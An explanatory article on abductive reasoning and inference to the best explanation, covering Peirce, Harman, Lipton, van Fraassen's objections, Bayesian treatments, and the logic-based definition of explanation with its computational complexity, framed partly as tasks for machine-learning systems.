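# Abductive reasoning in machine learning: choosing and generating the best explanation of what is observed

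## What is abductive reasoning, and what task does it set a machine?

Abductive reasoning, or abduction, means inferring a hypothesis that would explain what has been observed. A doctor does this when inferring a disease from symptoms, as does someone who concludes that the router is at fault when a web page will not load. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the word and classed abduction as a third basic kind of inference, alongside deduction and induction. Artificial intelligence researchers began studying it because a machine that diagnoses a fault or follows a story has to infer something that nobody stated.

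In *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) illustrate abductive reasoning with an everyday example. Jenny cleans her house and goes to work, leaving a window slightly open. When she comes home to a mess, she concludes that a thief has probably broken in.

Jenny infers that a thief has been in her house because a thief would explain the mess. Her inference is not deductive, because the conclusion of a deduction cannot be false when its premises are true, and her premises do not guarantee a thief. If she knew that thieves always leave a mess and that a thief had been in her house, she could deduce that the house was a mess without going home to look. Her inference is not inductive either, because she has no figures on messy houses. If she knew that ninety of the last hundred burglaries on her street had happened on weekdays, she could infer by induction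 that the next one would probably happen on a weekday too.

Abduction is harder to distinguish from induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) separates them by the appeal to explanation. Induction relies only on observed frequencies, while abduction may use frequencies but also depends on what would explain them. Someone who has seen many grey elephants, and none of another colour, may conclude that all elephants are grey because that would best explain what they have seen. This inference is abductive even though the evidence is a count. The philosopher Gilbert Harman went further and treated induction as a special case of abduction. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, gives the two the same logical profile because their conclusions go beyond their premises and can be overturned by new evidence.

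### Peirce's schema

In 1903 Peirce gave abduction a logical form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reproduces. With C for the observed fact and A for the hypothesis, it amounts to this:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be expected (Peirce's phrase is "a matter of course").
3. So there is some reason to suspect A.

For Jenny, C is the mess and A is the thief.

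The argument is invalid as a deduction of A. Its form, "if A then C; C; therefore A", is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, derive this form from a valid syllogism: everything in the bag was white; these balls were in the bag; so these balls are white. Swapping the last two statements gives an abduction: everything in the bag was white; these balls are white; so these balls were in the bag. The conclusion can be false even if the premises are true, because white balls can also come from a shop. In the same way, a dog could have made Jenny's mess. Peirce's own conclusion avoids the fallacy because it claims only that there is reason to suspect A. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, call the pattern "prudence-preserving",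 whereas deduction is truth-preserving. They mean that abduction yields a candidate worth investigating.

New information can also overturn an abductive conclusion even when all its premises remain true. Floridi and colleagues imagine footprints by a window and a missing laptop. Burglary is the best explanation until a friend writes to apologise for borrowing the laptop. Both observations still hold, but burglary no longer explains them best. By contrast, the conclusion of a valid deduction still follows when a premise is added. Logicians therefore call deduction monotonic and abduction non-monotonic. For a machine, this means that a single new fact can change the right answer.

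Abduction doesn't guarantee that its conclusion is true, but it can introduce something absent from the observations, such as the thief in Jenny's case. Peirce therefore called it "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea". In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. To explain this, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed an eighth planet that nobody had seen, and observers soon found Neptune. Adams and Leverrier could not have deduced an eighth planet from Newton's laws and the seven known planets.

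Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the schema doesn't introduce new hypotheses. A already appears in the second premise, so anyone who uses the schema must have thought of A beforehand. The schema gives Jenny a reason to take the thief hypothesis seriously, but it doesn't explain how she came up with it. It also admits very many hypotheses, because it doesn't require A to be consistent with what Jenny already knows or better than its rivals. A trained monkey that climbs through open windows would make the mess expected, and so would an earthquake that no seismograph recorded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a partial repair, which is to read "a matter of course" as meaning that A satisfactorily explains C, not merely that C follows from A. Far fewer hypotheses would then qualify. That is probably right, but the schema then depends entirely on what counts as a satisfactory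 explanation.

### Forming a hypothesis and accepting one

So the schema leaves open where hypotheses come from and which of them to believe, and the literature has been divided between these two questions ever since.

Peirce cared mostly about where hypotheses come from. In his mature view, abduction only begins an inquiry, which deduction and induction then complete. *Peirce and the Neo-Peirceans*, a chapter on his legacy, retells one of his examples. Landing at a port in a Turkish province, Peirce saw a man on horseback with four riders holding a canopy over him. He guessed by abduction that this was the governor, since he could think of nobody else who would receive such an honour. Deduction then works out what else should hold if the guess is right. Two later commentators, Bellucci and Pietarinen, propose that a governor would speak French. Induction tests this prediction by addressing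 the man in French. A hypothesis remains "on probation" until it has passed such tests.

According to Mohammadian's reconstruction in *Abduction*, Peirce thought people can pick out plausible hypotheses because evolution has given them an instinct for guessing that is fitted to the world. Peirce wrote that a physicist who meets a new phenomenon could imagine trillions of hypotheses, yet comes close to the correct one within a dozen guesses. He ranked the guesses for testing by how little money, time and thought they would take. A high rank did not make a hypothesis more likely to be true, since "abduction commits us to nothing". Scholars disagree on whether this ranking is part of abduction. Mohammadian includes it, while Salimi and colleagues report that most interpreters confine Peirce's abduction to forming hypotheses. The question can't be settled from Peirce's texts, because he described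 abduction as forming a hypothesis in one place and as choosing one in another.

Philosophers of science then largely stopped asking how hypotheses are invented. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach assigned the discovery of theories to psychology and only their justification to logic, and Mohammadian shows that Peirce's abduction was among his earliest targets. Reichenbach later wrote that there were no logical rules for building a "discovery machine". Some machines can now write hypotheses, but they learned to do so from text and don't follow a logic of discovery.

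Harman's 1965 paper named the other half of the subject inference to the best explanation (IBE). Harman defined it as inferring that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would. The inference therefore depends on a comparison, and Jenny must be able to reject the dog hypothesis before she is entitled to infer that there was a thief. It also ends in belief, whereas Peirce's ends only in suspicion. Harman wrote only briefly about what makes an explanation better, saying that it is presumably simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc, and explains more. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* points out that these remarks only introduce Harman's main thesis, about induction, and that Harman defined none of the terms, including plausibility. The same chapter questions whether the comparison always takes place, since scientists sometimes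 infer a hypothesis before any rival has come up and run the control experiment later, when a colleague suggests one.

Peter Lipton joined the forming and the accepting of hypotheses as stages of one process. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, words the rule with more care than its name suggests: infer the best of the competing explanations at hand, provided it is good enough. The proviso leaves room for scientists who look at every candidate and accept none. By "best" Lipton means what he calls the loveliest explanation, the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct, and the claim is that scientists use loveliness as their guide to what is likely. (Whether they are right to do so is a separate dispute.)

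Lipton's favourite example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who asked why childbed fever killed more women in one maternity ward of a Vienna hospital than in the other. In Mohammadian's account of the example, a first filter cuts the imaginable explanations down to a short list. Background beliefs keep astrology off it from the start, and the contrast between the wards removes diet and epidemics, which affected both alike. A second filter is experiment. Semmelweis changed the position in which women in the first ward gave birth, and the death rate stayed where it was. He then had the medical students disinfect their hands after autopsies, and the rate fell to that of the other ward. If several candidates survive both filters, their explanatory virtues decide, such as simplicity and scope. (The real Semmelweis was less tidy, and at times ignored alternatives that were available to him.)

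Salimi and colleagues describe Lipton's first stage as generating hypotheses. Mohammadian reads it more narrowly, as a filter that keeps the list of hypotheses short but does not produce any of them. The narrower reading fits the Semmelweis example better. The contrast between the wards showed Semmelweis where to look, but a filter could not have added matter from corpses to the list of possible causes.

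### Generation and selection as machine tasks

Salimi and colleagues turn the two stages into two tasks for a machine. In hypothesis generation, a system receives an observation *O* and produces its own candidate explanations *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ. In hypothesis selection, it receives candidates and picks or ranks them, and the best is labeled *h*\*. In a selection problem about Jenny, the system might choose whether "a thief broke in" or "Jenny watered her plants" better explains the mess. In a generation problem, it would receive the two observations and fill in a blank with its own explanation. Some selection problems instead require the system to judge whether a single hypothesis is acceptable, and some generation problems require a missing fact, rule or program rather than a sentence.

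The two tasks differ most in how researchers can grade them. A selection problem has an answer key, so a program can grade thousands of responses. Bhagavatula and colleagues chose multiple choice for this reason when they built ART, a dataset of short stories with the middle missing. A written explanation has no single correct wording, so a person or a program has to judge each one. But selection leaves the machine only part of the work, because whoever wrote the options has already invented the explanations. Frankfurt raised the same objection to Peirce's schema.

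Papers use "abductive reasoning" to mean either choosing an explanation or generating one, which makes their results hard to compare. Salimi and colleagues cite a survey in which abduction is the easiest of the three kinds of inference for language models, and a study in which models that were proficient at deduction often struggled with abduction.

### The machine-learning terms

Most recent systems for either task use a language model, a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the probabilities fit an enormous body of text. In an example from Floridi and colleagues, the likeliest continuation of "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is "Neil Armstrong". To write,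 the system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Always picking the most probable token gives one fixed answer, so when a task calls for several hypotheses, it helps to draw tokens at random according to their probabilities.

The probability of a whole hypothesis *h*, made up of the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, is the product of the probabilities of its words, each one conditional on the observation and the words before it:

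$$P(h \mid O) = P(w_1 \mid O) \times P(w_2 \mid O, w_1) \times \dots \times P(w_n \mid O, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

This number measures how likely the model is to write *h* after *O*, which can differ from how credible *h* is as an explanation. For example, "A thief broke in" will usually score higher than "a burglar effected entry via the casement", though both report the same event.

A system that writes text in this way is a generator. A classifier instead takes an input and returns a score or a label from a fixed set. To select an explanation, a classifier can score each candidate together with the observations, and the candidate with the highest score is selected. A generator can also select an explanation if we give it a lettered list of candidates and ask for the letter of the best one.

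Researchers adapt a trained model to a task mainly by fine-tuning or by prompting. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it further on examples of the task, such as several thousand observations paired with good explanations. In prompting, the user writes an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the parameters stay the same. Salimi and colleagues note that fine-tuned models typically do well on problems resembling their training examples, while prompting mostly steers abilities the model already has. A high score after fine-tuning may therefore partly reflect patterns specific to one dataset.

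Work on abduction in text also borrows from an older task, natural language inference (NLI). A system reads a premise and a second sentence and assigns the pair one of three labels: entailment if an ordinary reader would take the second sentence to be true given the premise, contradiction if the two cannot both be true, and neutral if neither holds. NLI researchers call the second sentence the "hypothesis", although it need not explain anything.

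A system could learn to label sentence pairs perfectly as entailment, contradiction or neutral without learning to tell a good explanation from an irrelevant statement. Suppose the premise is that Jenny came home to a messy house. "Jenny's house was untidy" is an entailment, and "Jenny came home to a spotless house" is a contradiction. "A thief broke in" and "Jenny has a brother" are both neutral, though only the break-in offers an explanation of the mess. Making the explanation the premise and the observation the hypothesis helps a little, because "a thief ransacked Jenny's house" entails the mess, but "an elephant ransacked Jenny's house" entails it too. The contradiction label could rule out the elephant only if the premise also included background knowledge about elephants and the width of Jenny's window.

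## Why should the best explanation be believed?

Jenny believes that a thief broke in because a thief would explain the mess better than anything else she thought of. That is a good reason only if better explanations tend to be true. Philosophers usually examine this assumption with Bayes' rule, which is the standard rule in probability theory for revising beliefs in light of evidence and has no term for explanation.

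### Bayes' rule and the messy house

For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*, the rule is:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H) \times P(H)}{P(E)}$$

*P*(*H*) is the prior, the probability of *H* before seeing the evidence. *P*(*E* | *H*) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if *H* is true. The result, *P*(*H* | *E*), is the posterior. To find *P*(*E*), we multiply the prior by the likelihood for every hypothesis and add up the products. The hypotheses must not overlap and must together cover every possibility.

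Suppose Jenny finds her drawers emptied onto the floor. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| What happened while Jenny was out | Prior | Likelihood of the mess | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A breeze blew through the window | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 20% |
| A thief broke in | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.0006 | 60% |
| A trained monkey climbed in | 0.000001 | 0.9 | 0.0000009 | 0.09% |
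| Anything else, including nothing unusual | 0.798999 | 0.00025 | 0.0002 | 20% |

Breezes are 200 times as common as thieves here, but a thief is 600 times as likely as a breeze to leave emptied drawers, so the thief is three times as probable an explanation. If Jenny had found only loose papers on the floor, which a breeze and a thief might be equally likely to leave, the breeze would have been 200 times as probable as the thief.

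The monkey hypothesis has the highest likelihood in the table, but its posterior probability is below one in a thousand. A machine that judged hypotheses only by how probable they make the observation would choose it.

Contradictions are the extreme case. A hypothesis has a posterior of zero if it contradicts something known for certain, which makes its prior zero, or if it rules out the observation, which makes its likelihood zero. But someone has to notice the contradiction before assigning the zero, and Bayes' rule does not provide a way to do that.

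### Likely and lovely explanations

The most probable hypothesis may explain very little. "Something disturbed the drawers" is almost certain, since the thief, the monkey and the breeze would all make it true, but Jenny learns almost nothing from it. Lipton therefore separates the likeliest explanation, the one most probably true, from the loveliest, the one that is most illuminating. His "likeliness" is close to the posterior, not the likelihood in Bayes' rule. "A thief climbed in through the open window and searched the drawers for cash" is lovelier than "a thief broke in", but less probable, because every added detail could be wrong.

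The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used this point to object to IBE itself. He argued that if a better explanation has to be more informative, and more informative claims can be false in more ways, then explanatory quality can't be a sign of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that this argument works only when one hypothesis consists of the other plus extra claims. The thief hypothesis is not the breeze hypothesis with extra details, so it can be both more informative and more probable.

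Lipton still has to show that loveliness is a guide to likeliness. He argues that the explanations scientists find lovely tend to be the ones they judge likely, and that this match is best explained by scientists using loveliness to judge likeliness. That is a reasonable argument about how scientists think, but it is itself an inference to the best explanation. It also concerns only what scientists judge likely, and those judgments could be wrong even if they perfectly matched what scientists find lovely.

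### The best of a bad lot

van Fraassen (1989), in *Laws and Symmetry*, has a more damaging objection, which philosophers call the bad-lot argument:

1. Reasoners can compare only the explanations that somebody has thought of.
2. The comparison shows, at most, which of those is best.
3. To believe the winner is to think it more likely true than false.
4. That is reasonable only for someone who already thinks the truth is probably among the candidates, and the comparison gives no reason to think so.

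Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) add in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that the gap would remain even if the best of all possible explanations were always true, because nobody chooses from all possible explanations.

The likelihood of 0.00025 in the last row of Jenny's table is the hardest number to defend, because that row covers causes nobody has listed. If that likelihood were ten times higher, the thief's posterior would drop from 60% to 21%. The thief would still be three times as probable as the breeze, but Jenny should no longer believe the thief explanation.

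Lipton once suggested dealing with unlisted causes by adding "none of the above" as a candidate. But "none of the above" makes no definite predictions, so we can't judge how well it explains anything. Dellsén's *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation* shows that giving it the lowest score by default doesn't work either. If every explanation automatically beat its own negation, the evidence would raise the probability of every hypothesis in a complete set of rivals, which is impossible because their probabilities must add up to one both before and after the evidence is considered.

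Peirce would have answered that people have an instinct for guessing well. Van Fraassen calls this reply "privilege" and rejects its evolutionary version because natural selection rewarded traits that helped in the past, which gives no assurance about new theories. For example, moth populations in industrial England grew darker as soot spread because pale moths were easier prey, which didn't require any ability to predict the change.

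Van Fraassen goes further, arguing that many unformulated theories would probably explain the evidence at least as well as our best one. They disagree with one another, so most of them are false. If we know nothing else that sets ours apart, we should treat it as a random member of this mostly false class, and so as probably false. The philosopher David Armstrong took van Fraassen to be "having a bit of fun" with this argument. Van Fraassen admitted that he thought he knew what was wrong with it, but said his diagnosis belonged to an epistemology in which IBE has no standing as a rule.

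The weak point is the word "random". Stathis Psillos replied in 1996 that scientists choose among theories that their background knowledge has already narrowed down. Ladyman and colleagues answered that defenders of IBE must still show that the truth lies inside the narrowed range. In a case like Jenny's they often can, because police officers and insurers have found out what happened in many ransacked houses, and their experience is evidence that the usual list of causes is nearly complete. Van Fraassen agrees that someone who already expects the truth to be among certain alternatives will choose the best of them. Even then the best may be improbable, just as the favourite in a race of six good horses can be more likely to lose than to win.

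The reply is much weaker for theories about things nobody can observe, because scientists arrived at much of the relevant background knowledge by IBE. In the 1980s, Richard Boyd tried to use this dependence on earlier inferences to defend IBE. Scientists rely on accepted theories when they design experiments and interpret data, and their methods keep producing accurate predictions. Boyd argued that the best explanation of this success is that the accepted theories are approximately true. Since scientists mostly reached those theories by IBE, he concluded that IBE must be reliable.

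Critics called Boyd's argument circular. Psillos responded that it uses the rule it defends but doesn't assume its conclusion as a premise, which he thinks is acceptable when there is no reason to distrust the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that such arguments can also support a bad rule, using the example of scientists who always infer the *worst* explanation. Their theories fail constantly, and the worst explanation of so much failure is that their method is reliable, so by their own rule they should conclude that it is.

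A simpler defence is based on past successes, such as the discovery of Neptune, but then failures must count too. Leverrier also explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist.

Other philosophers change the rule instead. Theo Kuipers would infer only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. This avoids the objection but doesn't entitle Jenny to believe there was a thief. Lipton's condition that the best explanation be "good enough" would entitle her to, but nobody has supplied a test for it. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, allows the inference only to someone who already has certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. This seems right as advice, but it requires most of the reasoning to be done before IBE begins.

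### Extra credit and a sure loss

Van Fraassen's other objection applies even when the truth is among the candidates. Suppose a reasoner uses probabilities but also rewards good explanations. The reward has no effect if it leaves the posteriors where Bayes' rule puts them, and if it raises some of them, a clever bookmaker can arrange bets so that the reasoner loses money whatever happens. Van Fraassen's argument for this is adapted from one by David Lewis and told as a story.

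Peter is watching tosses of a die with an unknown bias. He considers ten hypotheses, which put the chance of an ace at 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and gives each the same prior probability. A preacher then persuades him that if he sees a run of aces, he should give the hypotheses of strong bias extra credit for explaining it. After four aces in a row, Peter will therefore put the probability of a fifth at 0.9, instead of the 0.87 given by Bayes' rule.

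Before the first toss, a friend sells Peter three bets. Each price is the payout multiplied by its probability, which the two of them agree on:

| Bet | Payout | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 if the first four tosses are aces and the fifth is not | $325.05 |
| 2 | $1,300 if the first four tosses are not all aces | $970.67 |
| 3 | $300 if the first four tosses are all aces | $76.00 |

Peter pays $1,371.72 in total. If the first four tosses are not all aces, only bet 2 pays, and he gets $1,300. If they are all aces, bet 3 pays $300, and bet 1 will pay $10,000 if the fifth toss is not an ace. Peter now thinks the probability of a non-ace is 0.1, so he sells bet 1 back to the friend for $1,000, which brings the amount he receives to $1,300 again. Either way he loses $71.72, and he could have worked this out before the first toss.

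Peter loses money because the extra credit makes him sell too cheaply. Under Bayes' rule he would have asked about $1,283 for bet 1 and finished about $211 ahead after four aces, so the friend couldn't have been sure of a profit.

Van Fraassen claims only that anyone who commits in advance to a rule for updating beliefs should not choose one that adds a bonus for explanation. He doesn't think that rational people must always update by Bayes' rule, and he thinks they may also embrace a new theory without following any rule.

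### Explanation as a way to estimate probabilities

The most popular reply is to give up the bonus. On this view, which Lipton also held, people use explanatory considerations to estimate priors and likelihoods that they couldn't otherwise work out. Dellsén gives the example of a detective who finds a woman dead from a gunshot. Her brother reported the death, and there is no suicide note. The detective considers three hypotheses: the brother shot her, she shot herself, or the brother hired an assassin. The detective gives suicide a lower likelihood than the first hypothesis, because the first hypothesis explains the missing note and suicide does not. The detective also gives the assassin hypothesis a low prior, because hired assassins are rare. So the detective ranks the first hypothesis highest without calculating anything.

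The detective can rank the three hypotheses without knowing *P*(*E*), because it is the same for all of them and drops out of the comparison. To say how probable it is that the brother did it, she would need *P*(*E*), which depends partly on explanations that have not occurred to her. Dellsén concludes that IBE usually identifies a working hypothesis for further investigation. He allows exceptions, such as the atomic theory of matter, where he thinks scientists have good reason to regard every alternative as negligible. For most cases, though, his view of IBE is close to that of Peirce, who wanted hypotheses kept on probation.

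The reply also assumes that some priors are better than others. Many Bayesians deny this and allow any priors that obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical neighbour who gives the best explanations even higher priors than you do, for no reason. It is unclear what the neighbour should change to start taking explanation seriously. Dellsén accepts the point and offers his account only to Bayesians who think rational priors must meet further constraints.

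### Douven's simulations

Igor Douven, who had helped write the 1997 defence of van Fraassen, later defended the bonus itself. In his rule, each hypothesis starts with the product of its prior and its likelihood, as in Jenny's table. The reasoner adds a fixed bonus to the best explanation's product, then rescales the totals so that they sum to one. Suppose an urn holds either two violet balls and one green or two green balls and one violet, with equal probability. If someone draws a violet ball, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "two violet" from 50% to 67%, while Douven's rule, with a bonus of 0.1, raises it to 72%.

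Douven tested the rule on a simulated urn of ten balls with an unknown mix of the two colours. For each possible mix, the computer drew 500 balls, putting each one back before the next draw, and repeated this 1,000 times. Two simulated reasoners started from the same equal priors, one using Bayes' rule and the other using the bonus rule. Douven recorded the draw at which each was most likely to first give the true mix a probability above 0.9. The bonus rule reached that point sooner for every mix. Trpin and Pellert ran similar simulations in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations* (2019), but their reasoners were unsure how a coin had landed. Their version of the bonus rule gave the true bias a high probability more often than its Bayesian counterpart did.

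Douven, who finds the sure-loss objection unconvincing in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abduction, argues that a reasoner who finds the truth sooner might sensibly accept some risk of taking bets that together guarantee a loss. But speed is a poor measure by itself, because a method nobody should use can still be very fast. For example, a reasoner could leave its beliefs unchanged for the first nine draws from an urn, become certain after the tenth that the urn has exactly the mix seen so far, and never reconsider. If that reasoner ever gets the answer right, it will be at the tenth draw.

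Even without a bookmaker, the bonus looks bad when judged by the reasoner's own initial probabilities. Van Fraassen has Peter imagine a penalty for inaccurate forecasts, equal to the square of the probability he gave to whatever did not happen. Based on his initial probabilities, Peter expects a penalty of 0.1131 if he follows Bayes' rule and announces 0.87 after four aces, and 0.114 if he adds the bonus and announces 0.9. The difference is tiny, but it always favours Bayes' rule. A bonus can still lead to a lower penalty if the initial probabilities were badly off, but the reasoner can't know that beforehand.

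It is also hard to decide which hypothesis should get the bonus in Douven's rule. In the urn example, where the priors are equal, it can go to the mix that makes the draws most likely. In Jenny's table, the same policy would give the bonus to the monkey hypothesis, and a bonus of only 0.0002 would raise its posterior from 0.09% to about 17%. Outside the urn example, the rule therefore needs a separate standard for good explanations.

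### Simplicity, scope and coherence

The explanatory virtues are the usual candidates for that standard. A hypothesis is simple if it assumes little, has wide scope if it explains many different facts, and is coherent if it fits what we already believe.

Bayes' rule already rewards two of these virtues, scope and coherence with background knowledge. Scope affects the likelihood. If Jenny's laptop is missing as well, one thief explains both the mess and the missing laptop, while the breeze needs a second, unrelated event to explain the laptop, which lowers its likelihood. Coherence with background knowledge raises the prior. Adding a separate bonus for either virtue would count it twice.

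Simplicity is harder to justify. In some cases the preference for it follows from the laws of probability, since "a thief and a monkey broke in" can't be more probable than "a thief broke in". But scientists also prefer the simpler theory when neither theory contains the other. Einstein's special relativity and Lorentz's theory of the ether make the same predictions, so their likelihoods are equal, and any preference for Einstein's has to come from the priors. J. J. C. Smart argued that if there is a reasonable chance that the universe is simple, simpler theories deserve more credence. Van Fraassen objected that even if the universe as a whole is simple, the parts that science studies may be very complicated. For example, "all living descendants of Geoffrey of Monmouth" is a simple description, but picking out the same people by address and blood type would take a complicated one.

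The historical and psychological evidence is mixed. Bueno and Shalkowski examine well-known episodes from the history of science and find that arguments for a theory's virtues often assume that the theory is true. In Tania Lombrozo's 2007 experiments, people sometimes grossly overestimated the probability of simpler explanations. Other studies found that people overestimate the chances of an event merely because they can think of an explanation for it. Yet Douven analysed experiments on how people revise their probabilities and found that those who gave more weight to explanation tended to be more accurate.

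The virtues can also conflict. Skillful Reasoning's *Comparing Explanations* describes twelve listed by the philosopher Michael Keas, and notes that a slightly more complex explanation may cover a broader range of facts than a simpler one. Bayes' rule can settle such a conflict when the priors and likelihoods are known. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much simplicity to give up for broader scope.

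## How did logic-based AI define an explanation, and what does its consistency check cost?

Researchers in logic-based AI write knowledge as formal statements from which a program draws conclusions. Their definition of an explanation rules out contradictions, which Bayes' rule provides no way to find.

Their definition starts from a theory *T*, which contains the background knowledge, and a set *A* of assumable facts, the only statements a program may suppose without proof. An explanation of an observation *O* is a set *H* of facts from *A* that meets three conditions:

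1. *T* and *H* together entail *O*, so *O* is true in every situation in which they are true ($T \cup H \models O$).
2. *T* and *H* together are consistent ($T \cup H \not\models \bot$, where $\bot$ stands for a contradiction).
3. *H* is minimal, so no smaller part of *H* would entail *O* with the help of *T*.

The standard example is wet grass. Suppose *T* contains two rules, "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "if the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet", and the assumable facts are rain and the sprinkler. "It rained" and "the sprinkler was on" each meet all three conditions. Assuming both fails the third condition, because either one alone is enough.

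Suppose *T* also includes the statements that rain would have wet the road and that the road is dry. "It rained" still entails wet grass, but it now also entails a wet road, which contradicts *T*, so the sprinkler is the only remaining explanation. Neither new statement mentions grass or contradicts "it rained" by itself, so a program can find the contradiction only by working out what else the rain would have done.

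### Dropping the consistency condition

Without the second condition, rain would again count as an explanation, and so would much stranger hypotheses. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement. Suppose *A* also contains "a milk tanker spilled its load on the road", and *T* has a rule that such a spill makes the road wet but no rule connecting tankers with grass. A program can still prove that the grass is wet:

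1. The tanker spilled its load, so the road is wet.
2. So the road is wet or the grass is wet, because an "or" statement needs only one true half.
3. *T* entails that the road is not wet.
4. So the grass is wet.

The same steps would prove that the grass is dry, or that a thief ransacked Jenny's house. Any hypothesis that contradicts *T* would therefore entail every possible observation. Minimality would not rule out the tanker, because it is a single fact. Some logicians use paraconsistent logics, which typically block the fourth step so that a contradiction no longer proves everything. The tanker would then no longer count as an explanation, but rain still would, despite the dry road.

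Hypotheses can meet all three conditions and still be bad explanations. The hypothesis that a monkey sprayed the grass with a garden hose is consistent with *T*. So is the hypothesis that Jenny's shoes got wet crossing the lawn, which entails wet grass given a true rule that shoes only get wet on a wet lawn. But the wet grass explains the wet shoes, not the other way round. Programmers prevent such results by leaving shoes out of *A* and by writing rules that run from causes to effects. They therefore make much of the judgment about what explains what before the program runs. The program also can't propose anything outside *A*, so van Fraassen's bad lot objection applies to it as much as to any human reasoner.

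### Abductive logic programming

Around 1990 Antonis Kakas, Robert Kowalski, Francesca Toni and others turned the definition into a style of programming. An abductive logic program has three parts: if-then rules, "abducible" predicates about which the program may make assumptions, and integrity constraints. An integrity constraint is usually a rule that certain things can't all be true together, such as "the road is wet" and "the road is dry".

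A textbook example models how the bacterium *E. coli* feeds on lactose. To do so, it must make two enzymes, which requires expressing the genes that code for them. It expresses these genes when glucose is low and lactose is high, or when both are at a medium level. The sugar levels are abducible, and a constraint allows each sugar only one level at a time.

The program works backwards to explain why the bacterium is feeding on lactose. Feeding requires the enzymes, the enzymes require the genes, and the genes require one of the two combinations of sugar levels. The program can't prove either combination, so it assumes each in turn, checks it against the constraint, and returns both as explanations. The constraint stops the program from mixing the two, for example by assuming that glucose is both low and medium. In this toy model, the temperature is also low when glucose is low, so a temperature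 reading could help decide between the two explanations.

Designers of these systems disagree about whether satisfying a constraint means that the rules and assumptions must entail it or only be consistent with it. The two definitions often coincide in practice, because many logic programs treat whatever they can't prove as false and so describe exactly one possible situation. Consistency is also easier to test in these programs, because the test only has to look for violations of the listed constraints. But if nobody has recorded that the sprinkler is broken, the program will still give it as an explanation.

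### How hard the search is

Without the consistency condition, a program could find an explanation with almost no search. Because deduction is monotonic, it could assume everything in *A* and test whether *O* follows. If *O* follows, the program could remove unneeded assumptions one at a time until it had a minimal set. With the consistency condition, this method can fail because the whole of *A* may contradict *T*. The program must then search for a subset of *A* that entails *O* without contradicting *T*, and 30 assumable facts have over a billion subsets.

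Computer scientists describe this kind of difficulty with complexity classes. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. All known algorithms for NP-hard problems take more than polynomial time in the worst case, and usually exponential time.

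Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob published the standard analysis for the definition above in 1995. They asked how hard it is to decide whether an observation has any explanation at all, when the assumable facts are plain positive statements such as "it rained":

| What *T* may contain | Deciding whether an explanation exists |
|---|---|
| Facts and rules of the form "if *a* and *b*, then *c*" | Polynomial time |
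| The same, plus prohibitions of the form "not both *a* and *b*" | NP-complete |
| Any statements built with "and", "or" and "not" | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

Theories in the first row can't contradict the assumptions, because they contain no statements that anything is false. Adding prohibitions makes contradictions possible, and that alone makes the problem NP-complete. In the third row, even checking one candidate is hard. Deciding whether it is consistent with the theory is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether entailment fails, since one counterexample is enough to refute it. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains the problems that would be in NP if a machine could answer such questions in a single step. Most computer scientists believe that its hardest problems are harder than anything in NP.

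Bylander, Allemang and colleagues (1991), in *The computational complexity of abduction*, had already reached a similar result for a simpler model with no logical theory. Their model has a set of data, a set of hypotheses, and a function that maps each combination of hypotheses to the data it explains. The best explanation is the most plausible combination that explains all the data. Finding it is NP-hard in general, and they trace the difficulty to three sources. Some hypotheses are incompatible, and some cancel what others explain, as when a drug that lowers fever hides an infection. Requiring the most plausible explanation can also make the problem hard, even without either of these.

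Incompatibilities between hypotheses are enough to make finding an explanation computationally hard, because some hard logic puzzles can be restated as a search for an explanation. In these puzzles, each clue has a form like "*p* is true or *q* is false or *r* is true". Each clue becomes a datum to explain, and "*p* is true" and "*p* is false" become incompatible hypotheses, each of which explains the clues it satisfies. A compatible combination of hypotheses that explains all the data solves the puzzle, and solving such puzzles is an NP-complete problem.

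Bylander and colleagues also identify a class of problems that a program can solve quickly. In this class, no hypotheses conflict, adding a hypothesis never makes an explained observation unexplained, and the hypotheses have a strict order of plausibility. The program starts with all the hypotheses and checks each in turn, from least to most plausible, dropping it if the remaining ones still explain all the observations. Real diagnosis often breaks at least one of the three conditions.

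Other restrictions give only limited help. Selman and Levesque (1990), in *Abductive and Default Reasoning*, found that a program can generate some non-trivial explanations quickly. But deciding whether any explanation contains a given hypothesis is NP-hard, and so is producing one explanation from a prescribed set of assumptions. Checking whether measles could explain a patient's symptoms may therefore be harder than finding some explanation for them.

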